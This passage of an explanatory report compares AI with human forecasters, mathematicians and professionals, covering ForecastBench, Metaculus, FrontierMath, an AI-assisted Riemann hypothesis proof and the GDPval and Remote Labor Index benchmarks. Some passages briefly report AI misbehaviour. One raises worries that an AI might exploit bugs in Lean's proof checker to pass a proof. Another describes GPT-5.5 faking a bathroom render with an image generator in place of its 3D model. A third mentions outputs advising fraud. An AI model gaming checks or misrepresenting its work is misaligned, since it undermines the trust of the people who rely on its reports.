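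(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when f equals p, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe. The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. On events with a 70% chance of happening, even a forecaster who always says 70% would average 0.21.

Averaging several people's forecasts usually helps. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and it happens. They score 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, but their mean forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, their scores average 0.53 and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The gain is 0.04 in both cases, because the mean forecast's score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. A crowd's mean forecast therefore scores better than its members do on average whenever they disagree. It can still do worse than the best member, who scored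 0.01 when the event happened, but it's hard to know beforehand who that will be.

### AI against the public, the professionals and the crowd

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events, and its "dataset" questions are generated from sources such as economic statistics.

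AI passed the general public first. The median public forecast fell from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd within a year, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The best model at that point, GPT-4.5, still trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from the startup Cassi AI. If that system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. It was also the first system to rank above them on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so give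 less advantage to a machine that can look up a lot of data.

The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answer different, later questions. Comparing their scores requires a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* compares this to a race that one side left two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. On the leaderboard's scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is an uninformed guess according to Epoch AI, 0.039 is about 80. *The copier line* reports that by August the superforecasters' published market score was 75.6, based on 57 questions. They had made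 no new forecasts, so the drop must have come from the adjustment or from a change in which questions counted. The AI scores may have moved for the same reasons.

Some superforecasters also pointed out that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance (Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Chance has become a less convincing explanation because 17 entries were above the human score on the preliminary dataset leaderboard by July, although several came from the same developers.

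A fixed human baseline is a poor test of whether AI can beat today's forecasters. It comes closer to measuring Greenblatt's version of parity, because he compares AI working alone with people who have only older tools.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters, or "Pros", answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer, so that no bot could join the team through luck on the shared 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The table shows the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the Pros did better. The latest figure is from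 Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

These scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so one team could have a modest lead that the tournament was too small to detect.

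The best individual Pros are still ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May, ordinary models without special forecasting software were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's Community Prediction, which combines its users' forecasts. Metaculus had estimated that the special software was equivalent to another nine months of progress.

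On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants. Metaculus forecasters had earlier given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours on it, plus a couple of thousand dollars on data and computing power. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. The Cup also rewards whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. The results against the Pros are better evidence, and they suggest that AIs and the Pros are nearly equal.

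### Whether people still improve an AI's forecast

Metaculus scored the Pros and the bots as separate teams in its spring analysis and did not report how a combined team would have done. The arithmetic of the Brier score gives some idea of what to expect. Let A and H be the average scores of an AI and a person on the same questions, and let D² be the average squared difference between their forecasts. Their mean forecast scores

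(A + H)/2 − D²/4

The average is better than the AI alone whenever H − A is less than D²/2. If the two forecasts typically differ by 0.2, then D² is 0.04, and averaging in the person's forecast helps as long as the person's score is less than 0.02 worse than the AI's. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, any disagreement makes their average better than either forecast alone, so people who only tie with the AI can still be useful.

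Metaculus's logarithmic score also rewards averaging forecasts. A rough calculation from the spring results suggests that an equal mixture of the two teams' forecasts would have scored about one point better than the bots alone and about the same as the Pros alone. Ninety-nine questions are too few to establish such a small gain. Adding weaker forecasters can also lower a team's score a lot. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far behind the team of the ten best bots.

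Chess has no equivalent of this averaging, since a player has to choose one move. When the person and the engine disagree, someone must decide which is right, and a person who is a much worse judge than the engine will usually do better to defer. Older experiments on human-AI teams mostly resembled this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 of them in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence of how people would do with current AI, but they give reason not to assume that a person's final review improves the result.

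A more recent test measured how much information forecasters add to a prediction market's price, which already combines many people's views. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that leading models added close to nothing across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts were available. If this is right, AI may match people's scores partly by reproducing information already in the market price, and people would still have something to contribute. However, one human round is weak evidence, and the preprint comes from a forecasting organisation. Trading profits are evidence against the finding. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which would be hard to do by copying prices. But we tend to hear only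 about successful traders, and specialised trading systems may have information that general models don't.

Forecasters who work without AI are also getting harder to find. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasting too, writes that the best forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the Metaculus Pros do the same, their contest with the bots is closer to a comparison of people using AI with AI alone. A tie would then suggest that the Pros add little when they work in their usual way, even if their forecasts could add more when averaged with the bots'.

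Whether people are worth including also depends on what counts as output. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, so the same money would buy over a thousand. For ordinary questions, removing the people probably already produces more good forecasts per dollar. But a client facing a single decision important enough to justify the cost would probably still do better to ask both the superforecasters and the AI.

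### What contests leave out

Forecasting may have a ceiling that limits AI as well as people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance, the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score. The results so far fit their prediction, but they would also fit if AI were about to pull ahead. If they are right, forecasting contests could end up like correspondence chess, with all the strong entrants too close to rank. AI could still be improving at other work.

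Contests also differ from most work because somebody else writes the question, sets the deadline and decides the answer. A research group first has to decide which questions are worth asking. De Neufville thinks the harder problem may be working out how to use forecasts, since a person making a decision needs to know why something is likely and what would change it.

Developers can also use the many past forecasting questions to improve a bot. They can show it only the information available before an event, score its forecast, change its instructions and try again. This is possible only where someone has recorded clear outcomes. Even then, information about the outcome can leak into the test, which is partly why *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, casts doubt on claims of superforecaster-level accuracy based on past questions.

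De Neufville used to think poor judgement would hold AI back, but now believes that people often use judgement because thorough analysis would take them too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This supports the idea that doing a lot of work can make up for weaker judgement, but only where the relevant facts are mostly in documents and reading more of them is easy.

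AI's forecasting skill also seems to carry over unevenly to other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there thought it still trailed the best superforecasters on these. Such questions are harder to score because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. AI's forecasts over decades remain almost untested.

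Top human and AI forecasters also do poorly at predicting progress in AI itself, which they have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. All AI capabilities tend to rise together, so this may be one large mistake that shows up in many forecasts. Alternatively, the usual method of starting from historical rates may work badly for AI. Either way, success in general forecasting contests is little reason to trust these forecasters' predictions of when AI research will reach parity.

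## Mathematics, where AI is compared with a whole profession

Comparisons between AI and mathematicians have moved up through four levels. The first is contest problems, which have known answers that a gifted student can find in an hour or two. The second is research-level test problems, which also have known answers but may take a specialist days to solve. The third is open problems, which nobody has solved. The fourth is the output of the whole profession, which includes choosing problems, solving them and making sense of the solutions.

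By 2025, AI had passed almost every human at the first level. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school students. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of them and reached silver-medal standard. One of the four was a problem that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A year later, the company's general-purpose model Gemini Deep Think solved five problems and reached gold-medal standard, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025).

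### Human teams against a model on FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 questions ranging from advanced undergraduate problems to some that Fields Medalists find challenging. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest the organization held at MIT in 2025. About forty specialists and exceptional undergraduates formed eight teams, and each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. Epoch gave the same questions to OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark.

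| Who answered | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini | 22% | 5 |
| Strongest teams | 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

Whether AI beat humans here depends on whether "humans" means the average team, which o4-mini beat by less than one problem, or all the teams combined, which beat it by three. The removal test is clearer than either comparison. Every problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team, so people and AI together solved eight problems. Without the AI, the total would still have been eight, and without the people it would have been five.

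Epoch thinks both human figures are flawed. The average is too low because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects. The combined figure is generous because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. But the extra attempts helped less than they could have. If each team had independently had a 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would have solved about 81% of them. Together the teams solved 35%, so they must mostly have solved the same problems.

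The contest questions also differed in difficulty from the full benchmark. Reweighting the scores raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%, but the same correction gave o4-mini 37%, when it had scored 19% on the full set. Epoch settled on a rough human baseline of 30% to 50% and expected AI to pass it by the end of 2025. More time might have raised the human baseline, since the schedule allowed less than 12 minutes per question and participants reported spending about 40 minutes on their favourite one.

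These scores are now out of date. After the contest, Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, and in September 2026 it declared even that set saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it. But a test of this kind can't show AI outperforming the profession, because somebody had to know each answer before Epoch could grade it. Showing that would require problems nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in January 2026 Epoch began testing AI on some that had resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians.

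### Open problems that few people had tried

Some problems stay open because they are hard, and others because hardly anyone has worked on them. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems of both kinds. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* explains that the model had found neglected solutions on the internet. Ten days later, Harmonic announced that its Aristotle system had proved problem 124 in six hours, and a proof checker confirmed the result. This time the proof was new, but the problem has two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had omitted an important condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known theorem.

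Nobody had noticed this for years, so the result was still useful, but it wasn't evidence that AI could do what the profession had tried and failed to do. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, compared the difficulty to that of a mathematics competition.

### OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026

Much larger claims came the following October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, so the number of correct new theorems may be lower than 722.

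Of the manuscripts that people have examined closely, the most important concern the Riemann hypothesis. The zeros of the zeta function, the complex numbers at which it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are at the negative even integers, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. A "quasi-Riemann" result is the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above some fixed boundary below 1. kwnorton explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one OpenAI manuscript claims a boundary of 7/8 and another the weaker boundary of 11/12.

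Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. People contributed more to it than the phrase "AI proof" suggests. The argument used techniques that Dunn developed with Maksym Radziwiłł, people edited the text for readability, and OpenAI acknowledged that its work on the zeta function had departed from its standard procedure. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had also unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

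### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude over about six weeks. He published a short statement and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The full hypothesis implies both of OpenAI's boundaries, so the proof superseded the quasi-Riemann results within about seven weeks of the first manuscript.

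No one could read 17 million lines, but Lean can check them by passing each step to a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A valid proof may still prove the wrong statement, as happened with problem 124, and the kernel could have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, deals with both risks.

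The communities started from the statement of the hypothesis that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already reported on that work. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. On this basis, the communities declared full confidence that the proof is correct.

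Using several checkers was a reasonable precaution. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that there was a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, because AI had become very good at finding them. Some of his colleagues worried that an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead, though he hasn't seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He had just written a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

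Alpöge also claimed to have proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. The communities certified only the original, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT checked five main theorems, including the generalised version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland found no assumptions in them beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Broader versions of the hypothesis remain open.

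The evidence that the theorem is true is very strong. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had drawn up those rules "in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

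Lean can accept a proof before experts have confirmed that it addresses the intended conjecture, as a second set of November proofs shows. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. But Anthropic's paper acknowledged that whether its Lean statements match the conjecture "was judged only by AI readers", according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Until experts compare them, the code establishes only that the theorem as stated in Lean is true.

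### How much the people contributed

Alpöge has given the only detailed account of how he and Claude found the Riemann proof. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting but depends on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of linked transformations, and that Claude determined how many the proof needed. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

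Nobody outside Anthropic can test this account yet, though it may be accurate. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and floated on the stock market in the same week. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* notes that it was unclear at first how much Alpöge and Claude had each contributed, or how much computing power they had used. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had played a central role by telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

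A similar division of labour produced another OpenAI result that month. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work, VentureBeat reports. In both cases, a person with unusual knowledge chose the approach. Measuring how much that choice contributed would require giving the same model the same problem without the approach and seeing whether it found one itself.

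Mathematicians can keep better records of what AI contributed. For a paper in late 2025, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt labelled every paragraph as written by a human or by AI, and linked to the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* argues that the line between human and AI work isn't always clear, since someone has to write the prompts and select from the output. A full transcript would at least let others judge how much those choices mattered.

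Disputes over credit have already begun. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on how certain fluid equations can break down. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

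Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the Riemann proof when he did. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found Alpöge's statement messy and thought he should have explained the proof better before publishing it, according to Omni's *AI-chefen*. Both objections concern whether a proof that nobody can explain is a finished piece of mathematics, rather than whether the theorem is true. The removal test also depends on whether such a proof counts as finished.

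### The profession without its mathematicians or without AI

Kit Yates, a British mathematician, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Whether the profession has reached parity, the point at which losing the AI would do more damage than losing all the people, depends on what the profession is supposed to produce.

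| What counts as output | Loss without mathematicians | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems with machine-checked proofs | Perhaps small for some years | Probably most of them |
| Solutions to famous problems | Unknown | Anything from a short delay to many years |
| Human understanding | All of it | Some new ideas, and help in explaining them |

A raw count of theorems favours AI but means little, because a simple program could have produced endless true statements about adding whole numbers decades ago, and nobody would have wanted them. Proof length is no better a measure. Understanding AI estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines are more than all the Lean code people have ever written, but Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. VentureBeat reports that the shorter version has passed several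 independent checks.

A better count would include only theorems that answer a question somebody had already asked. Mathematicians would then have made part of their contribution in the past, by posing those questions. If they all stopped work tomorrow, AI systems could continue for years with the existing lists of open problems, and Lean could check their proofs. The lack of mathematicians would matter later, when those lists ran short and AI systems had to choose which new questions were worth asking. It would matter sooner for proofs written outside Lean, because they still need expert readers.

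Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, describes a project called Tau Ceti that already divides work this way. AI writes the mathematics and AI reviewers look for faults in it, but people own the roadmaps that set its direction. Machines might take over some of this judgement too. In a formal library, a program can count how many later proofs use a theorem, which gives a rough measure of its importance without relying on human opinion. But a new idea would score well only after others had built on it, and mathematicians have to choose problems before then.

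For famous problems, what people could have done without AI matters a great deal. Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. His draft of more than 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it isn't fit for submission. If his proof holds, the solution without AI would have been delayed only until he or someone else finished it; otherwise, the delay might have been much longer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

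Yudkowsky argues that this proof differs from AI's earlier successes because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. That is a strong reply to the charge of cherry-picking easy problems, but it doesn't show that AI can solve famous problems on demand. Two very different proofs in the same month, if both are right, would suggest that the mathematics needed was already within reach, which would fit the view that AI mostly brings forward results that were already close.

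Measuring mathematics by human understanding gives the opposite answer to counting theorems. Without people there would be no human understanding, so on this definition AI could never reach even adequacy, however good its proofs became. The definition reflects why mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nearly all of them already believed it was true. Tao said in March that they prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. So far they have not learned much from the solution, and James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, says that no human fully understands the proof.

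The proof still has some value, because large parts of number theory and some results in computing depend on the generalised hypothesis. Any result that assumed only the version Alpöge proved now holds without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why that version is true. Work to explain the proof has also begun. Within two days, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft guide to the methods, and Alpöge expects others to find much shorter arguments.

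Understanding the proofs may still become the bottleneck. Experts took up to three weeks to understand the quasi-Riemann proof. At that rate, one group would need about 42 years for all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, although a hundred groups could finish in five months. Most of the manuscripts are probably easier, and AI could help explain them. But only a few people in the world may be qualified to judge a given result, and they can't read faster to keep up with new proofs.

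## Paid professional work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most paid work cannot be scored like a chess game or checked by a computer like a formal proof. A sales quote or a floor plan is good enough when the customer accepts it, so comparing AI with professionals requires people to judge the results. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 do this, and their first results looked hard to reconcile. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best AI did at least as well as experienced professionals in nearly half of all comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best AI completed 2.5% of the projects.

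### How GDPval works

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of "economically valuable work", and GDPval covers a sample of such work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws on the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, limited to those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

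Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished work the professional produced for it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a quote for a client. The request comes with a spreadsheet of prices, and the quote has to meet international standards that the account manager must look up online. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. The AI gets the same request and files and returns its own version, without being able to ask questions first.

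Other professionals from the same occupation then judge the two unlabeled versions. They can prefer either one or call a tie, and each comparison takes over an hour on average. At launch, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks, had each model do every task three times, and had three people judge each result. The judges could sometimes guess which version came from AI, for example because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, which suggests that many verdicts depended on taste rather than clear mistakes.

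### What parity with experts means

A model's headline score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. If its work were exactly as good as the experts' and the judges never called a tie, it would win half the time, which is why people describe a score near 50% as parity with experts. Ties make this threshold easier to reach. If the judges called a tie in 20% of comparisons, a model as good as the experts would win 40% and lose 40%, for a score of 60%. A model that scored 50% would win only 30% and lose 50%.

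Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. It won 60% of comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so it was past parity by the stricter standard too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has since ranked newer models on the public tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 first in June. But it uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, so its rankings don't show how often the newer models beat professionals.

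The score measures how often AI does well but not how badly it does otherwise. When OpenAI asked additional experts about comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its version as bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. They rated it catastrophic in about 3% of these comparisons, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, they disagreed with the first judges and preferred the AI's version.

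Cotra's parity applies to a whole domain, while GDPval compares one AI with one expert on a task that a professional has already identified, described and supplied with the right files. An AI could win every comparison and still be of little use to a law firm with no lawyers if it couldn't find out what the clients needed. Conversely, GPT-5 won only 39% of its comparisons but worked about 90 times faster than the experts and cost about 470 times less, which might be enough for domain parity in a field where quantity can make up for quality.

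### What a professional saves by trying AI first

OpenAI also estimated how much time a professional would save by letting AI try a task first. The professional reviews the AI's version, uses it if it's good enough, and otherwise does the task from scratch. If H is the time the task takes a person, M the time the AI takes, R the time needed for a review, and w the share of AI versions that are good enough, the average time is

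T = M + R + (1 − w)H

A professional took 404 minutes to do a task unaided (H) and 109 minutes to review GPT-5's version (R), which GPT-5 produced in four to five minutes (M). Assuming that a version is good enough if it beats the expert's, GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time (w). The expected time with GPT-5 (T) is therefore about 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times faster. The same calculation with costs makes the work 1.18 times cheaper. If the professional keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough, the work becomes 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, trying AI first would have slowed the work down.

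Reviewing uses up most of the gain. On these figures, trying AI first saves time only if w is above about 28%. Even if every version were good enough, the review would still take nearly two hours, so the professional could work at most about 3.6 times faster. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons. If the other figures stayed the same, trying it once would make the professional about 1.5 times faster.

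These are calculations, not observations of people working this way. They leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which in some jobs could outweigh all the time saved. On the other hand, people would probably get quicker at reviewing and better at writing requests, and a manager would often have to check a human's work too.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work that freelancers had already done for clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought examples of their past projects for $41 each on average. After removing unsuitable projects and adding a few dozen from other sources, they had 240. These cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though the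 medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

The AI receives the brief and any accompanying files. In one project, it gets pictures of a set of earbuds and has to make a 3D model and five animations of the product's features. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the AI succeeded, meaning that its work meets the brief as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI succeeds.

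The Remote Labor Index's evaluators average about 11 minutes per project, while GDPval's judges take an hour or more. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time at launch, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails, since evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed 100% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

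The best system at launch, the AI agent Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded at cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos were far too short, such as 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

Scores have risen quickly since. The table combines figures from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with the 10 November leaderboard, as reported in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

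| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the rise comes from changes to the test. The first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July, each had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work until the second AI approved it or the budget ran out. Better tools can't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with more software and a longer time limit. The November record is also a single model's result, with Claude Opus 5.5 second at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third at 20.8%.

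The Center for AI Safety claims the score doubles every three months, which fits the first and last rows of the table. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so the trend has to slow soon.

### Why the two scores differ

GDPval's requests usually explain what the customer wants, where to find the data and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Other tests also suggest that finding the right information is hard for AI. The best model scored 12% on the long professional assignments in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one of these assignments, about a private equity deal, in which the AI has to search about 2,000 files. It also reports that nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal assignments.

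But context can't explain much of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because the Index's freelance briefs and files also contain all the necessary information. The type of output matters more. At least three-quarters of GDPval's public tasks call for no more than one file, usually a document or spreadsheet. Freelance projects often need several files that agree with each other, in formats that AI handles badly. One project asks for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of the bathroom, but it had made it with an image generator rather than from its 3D model, which was malformed.

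Faults like this are easy to miss. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI judges may be good enough for rankings like the one from Artificial Analysis, but not for deciding whether AI has caught up with professionals.

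Longer projects also give errors more chances to accumulate. If a project has n necessary steps and each independently succeeds with probability r, the chance of completing it is rⁿ. With 20 steps and 95% reliability on each, that chance is about 36%. Small improvements in reliability can have large effects, since 99% reliability on each step would raise the chance to 82%. If every project in the Remote Labor Index had 20 steps like these, raising the completion rate from 2.5% to 41.3% would only require reliability on each step to rise from about 83% to 96%.

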